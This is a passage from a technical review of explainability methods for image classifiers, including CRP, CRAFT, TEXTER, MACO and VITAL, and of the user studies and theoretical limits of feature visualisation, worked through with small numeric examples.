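Deletion and insertion need the least adaptation, because one can record f_v(x) instead of a class probability, as in the four-patch example. The 2026 comparisons described here all use class or answer probabilities, so their rankings are only indirect evidence about internal features. As with any baseline, the replacement must not activate the feature, or even a perfect map may score poorly.

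## Joining heatmaps to pictures of what a feature encodes, from 2018

From 2018, researchers combined heatmaps with pictures of what features encode. These methods use the given image to find which features matter and where, then illustrate each feature with pictures from elsewhere.

### A picture for every active channel

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) starts from the activations that one photograph produces in GoogLeNet. At each position on a layer's grid, the researchers list the channels from strongest to weakest activation and put each channel's feature visualisation next to its activation. They call this a semantic dictionary. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the list for one position might pair the largest activations with pictures of a floppy ear, a snout and fur. Another display shows a single picture for the whole vector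 of activations at each position, and scales the picture's area by the size of the vector.

The researchers prefer pictures to labels because labels lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several channels for floppy ears, which seem to differ in the ears' length, droopiness and surroundings.

A channel can be active without affecting the output, so the researchers also estimate how much each activation contributes to a class logit f. They multiply the activation by its gradient:

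c_k,ij = A_k,ij · ∂f/∂A_k,ij

Adding up the contributions of all channels at a position gives a heatmap. Adding up a channel's contributions over all positions gives a ranking of channels. In the invented layer from earlier, the logit weighted scales by 0.8 and green by −0.6, which gives these contributions:

| Position | Scales | Green | Sum over channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
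| Top right | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Bottom left | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over positions | 3.2 | −1.8 | 1.4 |

The last column is the class activation map, which doesn't show that green lowered the logit at top left. The bottom row shows that green lowered the logit overall, but not where. Only the full table shows both, and for a real layer it would have tens of thousands of entries.

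To shorten the explanation, the researchers use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of activations by a few groups. Each group consists of a map over positions and a mixture of channels, so it can have both a heatmap and a picture of what it encodes. One can factorise the activations to describe what the layer detected, or the contributions to describe what produced the current output. Each photograph needs its own groups.

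### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat and colleagues produce a separate pixel-level heatmap for each channel. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with a mask. LRP divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. CRP does the same but lets relevance through only in the channels that the user has chosen:

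R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) m_j R_j

Here m_j is 1 if unit j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 if it doesn't. In a layer where the user has chosen no channels, every m_j is 1. The mask applies to whole channels, so relevance can pass through a chosen channel at any position.

Take an invented network with three pixels, two features and one output:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₂ + x₃

y = h₁ + 2h₂

For the image x = (1, 1, 1), both features have an activation of 2 and the output is 6. LRP gives h₁ a relevance of 2 and h₂ a relevance of 4. Each feature received equal contributions from its two pixels, so h₁ passes 1 to each of x₁ and x₂, and h₂ passes 2 to each of x₂ and x₃. The full map is (1, 3, 2). A mask that lets relevance through h₁ only gives the map (1, 1, 0), and one that lets it through h₂ only gives (0, 2, 2). These two maps add up to the full map. The middle pixel has the highest score in the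 full map because both features use it, although neither depends on it more than on its other pixel.

The maps also depend on the output. Suppose the network has a second output, y′ = 2h₁ − h₂, which equals 2 for the same image.

| Output | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = h₁ + 2h₂ | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 2) | (1, 3, 2) |
| y′ = 2h₁ − h₂ | (2, 2, 0) | (0, −1, −1) | (2, 1, −1) |

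The activation of h₂ is the same in both rows, but it raises one output and lowers the other. Achtibat and colleagues found this pattern in VGG-16, among channels that respond to buttons. The channels had partly similar activation maps on pictures of laptops and remote controls, so they might have looked like duplicates from their activations alone. For "remote control", two channels that responded to round buttons had positive relevance, and one that responded to the layout of a keyboard had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were roughly reversed.

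A CRP map therefore measures something different from an LRP map that starts at the feature itself. Starting at h₂ gives (0, 1, 1), which divides up the feature's activation. The two maps differ only in scale in this small example, but in a deep network they can also differ in shape. If a channel responds to two iguanas and later layers use only one of those responses, a map of the channel's activation marks both animals, while the CRP map for the class marks only the one whose response was used.

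Users can combine conditions. The map includes relevance that passes through either of two channels if they are in the same layer, but only relevance that passes through both if they are in different layers. The method can also trace a channel's relevance back to channels in an earlier layer. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, one channel of VGG-16 seemed to respond to animals on branches. Much of its relevance came from earlier channels that responded to horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

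### Reading the separate maps

Because LRP conserves relevance, the sum of a channel's map measures how much the channel contributed to the output. In a photograph of a dog, a channel for fur contributed more to the logit than a channel for eyes, but the eye stood out more in the ordinary heatmap because its relevance was concentrated in fewer pixels. For example, if fur has a total relevance of 10 spread over 1,000 pixels and the eye has a total of 5 spread over 50, each eye pixel scores ten times as high as each fur pixel.

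In another example, an ordinary heatmap of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, mostly marked its head. CRP showed that channels for dots on the bird's body mattered most to the prediction. Channels the researchers labelled "red spot" and "black eyes" accounted for the marking on the head, and the "red spot" channel also picked up a red stripe in the tail.

A photograph of a green anole, a small lizard, is closer to the iguana example. The most relevant channels in VGG-16 included one for lizard heads and legs, one for a dark spot with a bright border, which marked the eye, and one for green vegetation. Another seemed to respond to grainy texture, and its map covered both the lizard's scales and the stone wall. An ordinary heatmap would have merged all of these into one patch of colour on the animal.

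CRP inherits the weaknesses of LRP, including that maps from different starting points converge, as Sixt and colleagues found. It helps to compare a channel's map with those of a few randomly chosen channels before interpreting it.

### Choosing example images by relevance

A CRP map shows where a channel mattered, but it takes other pictures to show what the channel encodes. Achtibat and colleagues use photographs from a dataset. The usual choice is the channel's top-activating examples, which have the largest activation summed over all positions i:

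T_act(x) = Σ_i z_i(x)

Relevance Maximisation (RelMax) ranks the images by the channel's relevance to an output instead:

T_rel(x) = Σ_i R_i(x | θ)

where θ stands for the chosen output and any other conditions. In both formulas, the user can replace the sum with the largest value, which favours images where the feature is strong in one place.

The rankings differ because relevance also depends on what later layers do with the activation. Suppose a channel for scaly texture has an activation h, another channel has an activation k, and a unit in the next layer computes

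u = ReLU(2h − 3k)

In a photograph of a wicker chair, h is 10 and k is 7, so u is 0 and no relevance reaches the channel through this unit. In a photograph of an iguana, h is 6 and k is 0, so u is 12. If the output depends positively on u and on nothing else, ranking the photographs by relevance puts the iguana first, whereas ranking them by activation puts the chair first.

The chosen images may still contain a lot that is unrelated to the channel. The researchers therefore crop each one to the receptive field of the most active unit, compute a heatmap for the channel and black out areas that score below 40% of the maximum. In one set of examples, it was hard to see what the full-size pictures had in common, but cropping and masking left mostly red and orange parts.

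RelMax helps show how the network uses a feature. It is less useful for explaining why a feature responded to a particular image, because it drops images like the wicker chair, where the channel responds but the output doesn't depend on it. The top-activating examples would explain the response to the chair better, since they show everything that excites the channel. The RelMax examples also change with the output, so the same channel can have one set for "iguana" and another for "terrapin", and neither set describes the channel as a whole.

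### A watermark in the "safe" class

Achtibat and colleagues used both methods to investigate a photograph of a safe. The ordinary heatmap marked a horizontal band across the middle, where the photograph had a watermark. Several channels in one layer of VGG-16 accounted for most of the relevance there. The channels' top-activating examples suggested that they responded to white strokes, and the RelMax examples narrowed this to white strokes in written characters.

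Relevance is only an estimate, so the researchers also set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its top four classes. The channels helped the network recognise the safe, but it didn't need them to give the correct answer. This test used a single photograph, so the network might still depend on the watermark in others.

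They then looked for other classes in which one of these channels, number 361, was highly relevant. A heatmap of the safe alone would not have revealed these classes. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers contained similar watermarks, often faint enough for a person to miss easily. However, the same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting it would remove the network's reliance on watermarks but could make it worse at recognising pumas and webs.

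### The user study of CRP

To test whether these explanations help people, Achtibat and colleagues trained two versions of VGG-16, only one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. They recruited participants through an online work platform, 25 for each explanation method. Participants saw explanations of predictions on images with the border and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. In the table, the true positive rate is the share of correct answers when the border had an effect, and the true negative rate is the share when it had none. Guessing would give 50% for both.

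| Explanation | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants using CRP were significantly more accurate than those using any other method, including LRP and SHAP. Even so, when the border had no effect, they wrongly said it did more than a quarter of the time. Participants using Grad-CAM often noticed when the border mattered, but did barely better than chance at recognising when it didn't.

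Participants' confidence poorly predicted their accuracy. Participants shown integrated gradients performed close to chance but were the most confident, at about 77%, compared with about 76% for CRP. Participants also rated the CRP explanations as the least clear, perhaps because they contain more information.

Participants in the study knew in advance which artefact to look for, whereas someone examining a real network usually doesn't. Their technical backgrounds may also have varied, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge. The CRP group saw separate heatmaps together with example images, so it is unclear which of the two helped. A black border is also easy to recognise in an example image, unlike many internal features. The results support using CRP to check for a suspected artefact, but they are weaker evidence that people can use it to identify an unfamiliar feature.

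### CRAFT: concepts from crops of many images

CRP treats each channel as a concept, although a concept may be spread over several channels. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for directions instead. They collect the images that a network assigns to one class, whether or not the assignment is correct, and cut random crops from them. They resize each crop, run it through the network and average the activations at a chosen layer over the grid. This gives a table A with one row per crop and one column per channel, which they factorise with NMF:

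A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a direction that the method treats as a concept, and each row of U contains the strengths of the concepts in one crop. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* factorises one photograph at a time. CRAFT uses the same directions for a whole class, so it can illustrate each concept with the crops in which that concept is strongest.

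For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and solves for the non-negative strengths u that best reproduce the image's activations. Suppose a layer has three channels, and the concepts are "scales", along (2, 1, 0), and "leaves", along (0, 1, 2). Activations of (4, 3, 2) equal 2 × scales + 1 × leaves, so two thirds of the middle channel's activation comes from scales and one third from leaves. An explanation of any single channel would not show this split.

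To score the concepts, CRAFT multiplies each strength by a random number M_i between 0 and 1, passes the altered activations through the rest of the network and measures how much the output Y varies. The score of concept i is its total Sobol index:

S_i = E[Var(Y | M_~i)] / Var(Y)

M_~i stands for all the random numbers except M_i, so the numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept i varies. If the logit in the example is 3 × scales + 1 × leaves, then Y = 6M₁ + M₂, and the scores are 36/37, or 0.97, for scales and 0.03 for leaves. The contributions differ by a factor of 6 but the scores differ by a factor of 36, because variance squares the differences. The score also has no sign, so scales would still score 0.97 if they lowered the logit by 6 instead of raising it.

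Fel and colleagues compared these scores with those of TCAV, an earlier method that relies on derivatives. They removed concepts in order of importance on more than 100,000 images, and the class logit fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with TCAV's. Because this test measures the effect of removing concepts, it is evidence that the network uses the directions. The test covers only the part of the activations that the factorisation reproduces, and it doesn't show that the crops describe the directions correctly.

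The last step maps a concept back to the image. Ordinary backpropagation can't pass through the strengths u, because they come from a search rather than from a layer of the network. CRAFT instead uses the conditions that the best solution must meet to calculate the derivative of u with respect to the activations. In the example, raising the third activation by 0.12 raises the strength of leaves by 0.05 and lowers that of scales by 0.01. Combining this derivative with the network's gradients gives the effect of each pixel on each concept, so any of the earlier heatmap methods can draw a map for the concept.

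A concept may still mix several things. When its crops make little sense together, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer to get finer concepts. To test the result, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, one of which came from a different concept, and asked them to find the odd one out. Experts succeeded 70% of the time with the original concepts and 75% with the finer ones, while lay people succeeded 61% and 67% of the time, but only the lay people's improvement was statistically significant. All of these rates are far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the groups look coherent to people, although that doesn't establish what the network responds to in them.

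### Whether concepts help people predict a classifier

Fel and colleagues also tested CRAFT on the prediction task that Colin, Fel and colleagues had used for heatmaps. The scores below are people's accuracy at predicting the classifier's decisions on new images, divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations didn't help. ACE is an earlier method that finds concepts by clustering image segments.

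| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background, people shown only the concepts did slightly better than people shown Grad-CAM, and adding the concepts' maps helped considerably more. On leaves, CRAFT's lead over SmoothGrad was only 0.02, which is weak evidence about the value of concepts. On foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who saw none, which suggests that the lack of a picture of each concept was not the only reason heatmaps failed on this task.

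### From synthesised images to phrases

A more recent approach describes the features in words. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, present a method called TEXTER, which explains one prediction in four steps:

1. Use integrated gradients to find the six units in a layer that contribute most to the predicted class.
2. Synthesise an image that maximises the sum of their activations, using MACO to keep the balance of coarse and fine detail close to that of natural images.
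3. Convert the classifier's activations for this image into the vector space of CLIP, a separate model in which images and matching texts have similar vectors.
4. Compare the result with about 130 candidate phrases and return the three most similar.

A language model generates 100 of the phrases from the class name, and a vision-language model generates 30 from the photograph. The conversion to CLIP's space is a linear map plus a constant, which the researchers fit on a fifth of the ImageNet training images.

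Earlier methods such as Text-To-Concept describe the whole photograph. For one prediction of "person", Text-To-Concept returned "sedan shape" because the picture contained a car, while TEXTER returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". When a network misclassified a water snake as a stick insect, TEXTER's phrases for the wrong class included "slender antennae". Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that the network had mistaken twig-like fragments in the background for an insect's limbs. This is plausible, but they didn't remove the fragments to see whether the prediction changed.

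The synthesised images work well for convolutional networks, but for vision transformers they work well only with a sparse autoencoder. When Yamauchi and colleagues ran the images back through the vision transformer ViT, it gave the original class for 11% of the images made using ordinary units and 99% of those made using autoencoder units. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the autoencoder lowered the rate from 92% to 83%. A high rate shows that the optimisation produced strong evidence for the class, but not that the photograph contained the same evidence.

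The scores for the phrases have a similar problem, because most measure how well the phrases match TEXTER's own synthesised images. The table gives the CLIP similarity between phrases and images for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Phrases | Match with TEXTER's synthesised images | Match with the original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the candidates | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.231 | 0.317 |
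| TEXTER | 0.238 | 0.311 |

Each method scores best on the kind of image used to choose its phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues reasonably argue that matching the photograph only rewards a good description of its contents, but matching the synthesised image also rewards a good description of that image, whether or not it reflects what the network detected in the photograph. In both columns, random phrases score almost as well as those from the best method, because nearly all the candidates suit the class.

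Another test avoids this circularity. The researchers used a segmentation model to find the region each phrase describes, then deleted or inserted that region and measured the class score. TEXTER did better than Text-To-Concept and random choice on all five networks, though often only slightly. For ResNet-50, its deletion area was 0.280, compared with 0.300 for random phrases. These results support the choice of regions more than the wording of the phrases. As Yamauchi and colleagues point out, "cat body" and "striped pattern" can cover much the same pixels, so the test can't show which of them mattered.

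TEXTER is also limited to its list of candidates, so it can't identify a watermark unless one of the two models has generated that candidate. A model given only the class name is unlikely to do so and will more often generate things that people already associate with the class. This makes the explanation plausible regardless of what the network used.

### Borrowed pictures

All these methods use other images to show what the feature encodes. The given image determines which of them a person sees and which parts of it the heatmap highlights. Those other images may show a property that played no part in the feature's response to the given image.

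In an example from CRAFT, ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT illustrated the two most influential concepts with crops of dirt and crops of ski trousers. Fel and colleagues infer that the network had learned to associate ski trousers with people who shovel snow, and responded to the astronaut's trousers in the same way. This explains more than a heatmap could. But pictures of ski trousers can share padded fabric, deep folds and the shape of a leg, and the astronaut's suit has all three. The concept's strength doesn't show which of them produced it.

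*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that its displays assume each channel has a fairly consistent meaning across images, and that some GoogLeNet channels don't, such as those that respond to both cats and cars. Choosing examples by relevance to the predicted class helps with these channels, because images of cats will rarely rank highly for a class of car. It doesn't help when the channel might be responding to different things within one class, such as the texture, colour or outline of an iguana.

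The given image can sometimes narrow down what a channel responds to. The "grainy texture" channel was relevant on both the anole's scales and the stone wall, which suggests that it doesn't need the outline of a lizard. It is harder to tell what the "red spot" channel responds to in the flicker. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that colour matters because the channel's masked examples are all red, but those examples may also share a shape or a contrast with their surroundings. Recolouring the spot in the flicker's photograph and measuring the channel again would show whether the red mattered there.

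## Testing whether synthesised images explain ordinary responses, from 2020

A feature visualisation usually excites its feature much more strongly than any photograph does. But most people want to explain responses to photographs, and a synthesised image can fail to do that in three ways. People may be unable to work out from the image what excites the feature. The image may excite the feature through different units than a photograph would. Or it may show only one of several things that excite the feature. An image can have any one of these faults without the others, so each needs its own test.

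### Picking the photograph that excites a channel

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can use synthesised images to predict a channel's activation. Participants saw two photographs, one that strongly excites a channel of InceptionV1 and one that excites it very little, and had to pick the one that excites it more. They could consult nine reference images that strongly excite the channel and nine that do the opposite. The references were synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* in some trials and photographs in others.

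Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the references were photographs rather than synthetic images, they were more accurate, more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right. A second experiment tested 23 people, 13 of them unfamiliar with convolutional networks, on 80 channels and varied the number of references.

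| Experiment and references | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strongest | 64% | 73% |

Experts did not do significantly better than lay people. Choosing channels whose visualisations looked easy to interpret did not help much either, so the published examples of feature visualisation are probably not unusually favourable.

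The comparison favours photographs in one respect, because the two images participants chose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues accept this but argue that explanations should be about natural images. A more serious problem is that participants can succeed without knowing what excites the channel. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, its top-activating examples show whole dogs, and anyone who picks the photograph with a dog in it will be right. The experiment shows that photographs help people predict which other photographs excite a channel, but not that they help people identify the part or property responsible.

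### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues removed this shortcut in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by showing participants two copies of the same photograph. They chose a photograph that strongly excites a channel of InceptionV1 and covered a 90×90-pixel square in each copy, placing it where it lowered the activation most in one and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excites the channel more. Knowing that the channel has something to do with dogs no longer helps if both copies show a dog.

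Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions, and each person completed 18 main trials. Two of the researchers also did the task as experts. The "blurred" references were photographs with only the patch that most affected the channel's response left sharp.

| References | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
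| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images raised accuracy by only seven percentage points compared with showing no reference images, and photographs did just as well. People can get some trials right without knowing anything about the channel. Always picking the copy in which the main object is more visible gives 63% accuracy, as does always picking the copy whose square hides the less varied patch.

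The equal scores are only weak evidence that synthetic images and photographs are equally informative, because the task may not separate good references from poor ones. People got only 66% right even with the blurred photographs, which showed them the patches that mattered. A square of fixed size may also cover just part of what excites the channel. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects. But even the experts, who had designed the task, didn't exceed 73%, which suggests that none of these references lets people reliably predict what a change to the image will do.

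### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used InceptionV1, a small, old network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether larger or more accurate networks are easier to interpret. They reused the task of choosing between two different photographs and applied it to nine networks, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images, and others had first trained on 400 million. They chose 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. After quality checks, 76,000 responses remained.

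With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Network size, training data and classification accuracy did not make units easier to interpret, and units in the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret than those in InceptionV1. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network the researchers tried them on, and tended to be less helpful for more accurate classifiers. Training ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples made its synthetic images considerably more useful, though still less so than photographs. People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right when the references were synthetic. The researchers tested vision transformers only with photographs, because they found no convincing way to synthesise coherent images for these networks.

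In these trials, participants chose between photographs from the extremes of a unit's range. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on the 400 million images, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same references but drew the two photographs from less extreme parts of the range. At the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic references. In a set of a million photographs, the 99th percentile is roughly the 10,000th strongest response, which is still much stronger than most. The response that someone wants to explain in a particular photograph will often be weaker than that.

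Part of this drop may come from the task itself, since two photographs with more similar activations are harder to tell apart even for someone who knows what the unit responds to. Part may also come from units that mix several features. The study treats each unit as one feature, but there may be no set of pictures that explains a mixed unit simply.

### Path similarity

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, test whether a network processes synthesised images normally by comparing its activations on synthesised and ordinary images. People's mistakes don't show this, because people might misread a good picture. The paper first shows that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations unrelated to its normal behaviour. It then examines how far the visualisations and normal behaviour diverge in a network that nobody has tampered with.

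Their comparison uses the class logits of InceptionV1, since it is clear what each of these is meant to respond to. If a synthesised image for "cat" contains what the network looks for in photographs of cats, it should activate similar units in the earlier layers. For two images x and y, let s_l(x, y) be the Spearman correlation between their activation vectors at layer l. This correlation compares only the order of the units from weakest to strongest. Averaging it over pairs of images gives S_l, the path similarity between two groups of images, which we can rescale as

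P_l = (S_l(synthesised, same class) − S_l(different classes)) / (S_l(same class) − S_l(different classes))

The terms "same class" and "different classes" without "synthesised" refer to pairs of photographs. A value of 1 means that synthesised images resemble photographs of their class as closely as these photographs resemble each other. A value of 0 means that they resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do. In an invented layer with four units, the calculation could look like this:

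| Image | Activations of the four units | Correlation with cat photograph A |
|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph A | 9, 5, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Cat photograph B | 12, 3, 4, 0 | 0.8 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 3, 5, 9, 1 | 0.2 |
| Synthesised cat | 30, 2, 20, 5 | 0.4 |

With one pair of each kind, P_l is (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.33. The score depends only on the order of the activations, so the synthesised cat's much larger activations do not lower it.

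In roughly the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the rescaled similarity was close to 0, and it rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation led to the same conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues say it would be acceptable for a synthesised image to differ from photographs in low-level details such as edges, but the similarity was also low in layers that *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects. *Feature Accentuation* later applied path similarity to images that start from a photograph.

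They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. The measurement doesn't fully support this, because the correlation weights every unit in a layer equally, whether or not the class logit depends on it. For example, photographs of aeroplanes share a blue sky, so a synthesised aeroplane without a sky would be less similar to them even if it contained everything the logit uses. But missing backgrounds are unlikely to explain why a synthesised cat is no more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of a pizza is. Even high similarity in a late layer wouldn't show that the network processes synthesised and natural images in the same way, because two images can produce similar activations there through different units in earlier layers.

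### What can be inferred from a maximising image

Geirhos and colleagues also prove limits on what anyone can infer about a feature from the image that activates it most. They treat the feature as a function f that takes an image x with d pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The user receives a perfect feature visualisation, which consists of the images with the highest and lowest activations and those two activation values. The user may apply any rule to this information to predict f(x) for other images.

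Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the user knows only that f is a neural network. For any feature and any rule, another possible feature has exactly the same visualisation, and the rule does no better on it than guessing the midpoint. No rule is guaranteed to tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum, either. The same holds if the user knows that f consists of straight pieces, or that it never falls as its inputs rise.

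Two invented features with a single input x illustrate this. One rises slowly from 0 to 0.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, and then steeply to 1. The other rises steeply to 0.9 by x = 0.1, and then slowly to 1. Both have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, so they have the same visualisation, but at x = 0.5 their activations are about 0.06 and 0.94.

Even a weighted sum of several pixels cannot be recovered from the image that maximises it. With two pixels, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both reach their maximum when both pixels are 1. This happens because each pixel can vary independently between 0 and 1. If the image had a fixed length instead, as in the original method from 2009, the maximising image would be proportional to the weights and would reveal them.

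The theorem concerns guarantees in the worst case over all possible images, including static, so it doesn't conflict with the 82% that people achieved in the first experiment. Those participants judged only photographs, saw several images per channel and could draw on what they knew about objects. Geirhos and colleagues list constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input as the two exceptions that permit exact prediction. A limit on how quickly f can change also helps if it is known and strict enough.

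### Several facets

If a feature responds to both cats and cars, a synthesised cat can have a high path similarity to photographs of cats and a low one to photographs of cars. A low average path similarity across all the photographs that excite the feature could therefore mean either that the synthesised image is abnormal or that it shows only one facet of the feature. Sorting the photographs into groups and comparing the synthesised image with each group separately can distinguish the two cases. If the image has a high path similarity to the cats but not to the cars, the average is low because the image is missing a facet.

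The human experiments tried to cover several facets by synthesising nine images at once and rewarding differences between them. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for the largest reward at which the images still excited the unit at least as much as every photograph in the dataset. This makes networks comparable, but it can exclude weaker facets. Suppose synthesised cats can raise a unit's activation to 10 and synthesised cars only to 8, while the strongest photograph, of a cat, reaches 9. No synthesised car then meets the requirement. Borowski and colleagues similarly point out that maximising activation can miss features that reach only 70% of the maximum.

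Missing facets might also explain why accuracy fell with less extreme photographs, if weaker responses came from different objects. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether units' activations formed separate clusters and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, which they take as a sign that the unit behaves similarly across the range. This makes it unlikely that cats and cars, for example, produce clearly separate strong and weak activations, but a single peak would also appear if their activations overlapped.

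### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Later methods try to make synthesised images more like photographs. One is MACO, which Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They found that when they used the Fourier method, which builds the image from waves, on the logits of a vision transformer, the images contained far more fine detail than natural ones, even though the method's scaling favours broad waves. MACO prevents this.

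Each wave in an image has a Fourier coefficient, a complex number

z = r e^(iφ)

where the magnitude r is the wave's strength and the phase φ determines where its crests lie. MACO sets each r to its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

φ* = arg max E[f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))))]

F⁻¹ turns the coefficients back into an image, τ is a random crop with added noise, and E is the average over these random changes. For example, a coefficient of 3 + 4i has a magnitude of 5. The ordinary Fourier method could change it to 6 + 8i, which doubles the magnitude. MACO could change it to 4 + 3i, which keeps the magnitude at 5 and changes only the phase, moving the wave. MACO changes only the phase because experiments show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, so moving the waves is enough to draw an object.

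MACO also averages the pixel gradients over the 256 optimisation steps to find which parts of the synthesised image mattered most, and makes the rest transparent, which removes some distracting background. The resulting map locates evidence in the synthesised image, but not in a photograph that someone wants to explain.

In three networks, MACO's images produced intermediate-layer activations closer to those of real photographs of the same class than the Fourier method's images did. For ResNetV2, the distance was 1,248 with MACO and 1,837 with the Fourier method. This suggests that the networks process MACO's images less abnormally, but the comparison doesn't include the distance between real photographs, so it isn't clear how much of the gap remains. The random crops and noise also made the images more natural but weakened the response. Without the crops, noise or transparency, the logit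 for the transformer FlexiViT reached 11.7 instead of 5.1.

Fel and colleagues repeated the covered-squares task with 174 people, using class logits from three networks. People who saw MACO's images did significantly better than those who saw images from the Fourier method. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people with no references. The study did not test photographs as references, so it doesn't show whether MACO overcomes the original objection that photographs are at least as useful as synthesised images. Results for class logits may also not carry over to internal features, as with the user studies of heatmaps.

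The fixed magnitudes can be misleading. If a feature responds to a fine, regular weave that fills the whole image, the best picture needs unusually strong waves of one width, which MACO doesn't allow. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, particularly if the network relies on something spurious. MACO also has no specific way of handling facets, since it still searches for a picture with a high activation.

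### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) synthesises an image to match the activations of a set of reference photographs in the layers before the feature, rather than to maximise the feature's own activation. For a class logit, the references are random training images of that class. For an internal feature, they are the crops most relevant to it, each from a different photograph.

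VITAL compares how often each channel takes high, medium and low values, but not where it takes them. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the synthesised image, and 0, 2 and 8 in a reference. The method matches the highest with the highest and the lowest with the lowest, so the targets for the three positions are 8, 0 and 2. The loss for each layer is the mean squared difference from these targets:

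L = (1/n) Σ_i (z_i − t_i)²

Here z_i is an activation in the synthesised image, t_i is its target and n is the number of activations. In the example, L is (9 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 3.7. With several reference images, VITAL sorts the activations from each, averages the values at each rank and assigns the averages as targets. It then uses the gradient of the loss to change the pixels, with small penalties for roughness and extreme values. The loss discourages repeated ostrich heads because they would produce too many high values in the channel for heads.

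For internal features, matching plain activations would reproduce whatever the reference images have in common. If most crops that activate a beak detector also contain grass, the synthesised image would contain grass too. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the feature, usually computed by layer-wise relevance propagation, and matches the products. If the channel for grass has an activation of 6 but no relevance to the beak detector, the product is 0, so adding grass to the image does not improve the match. This depends on accurate relevance scores, and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation give nearly the same scores for different features.

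Görgün and colleagues checked how often a network assigns a synthesised image to the intended class. They also checked how often CLIP, which was not used to make the image, assigns it to that class. The network had correctly classified the photographs in the table.

| Images | ResNet50, same network | ResNet50, CLIP | ViT-L-16, same network | ViT-L-16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
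| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

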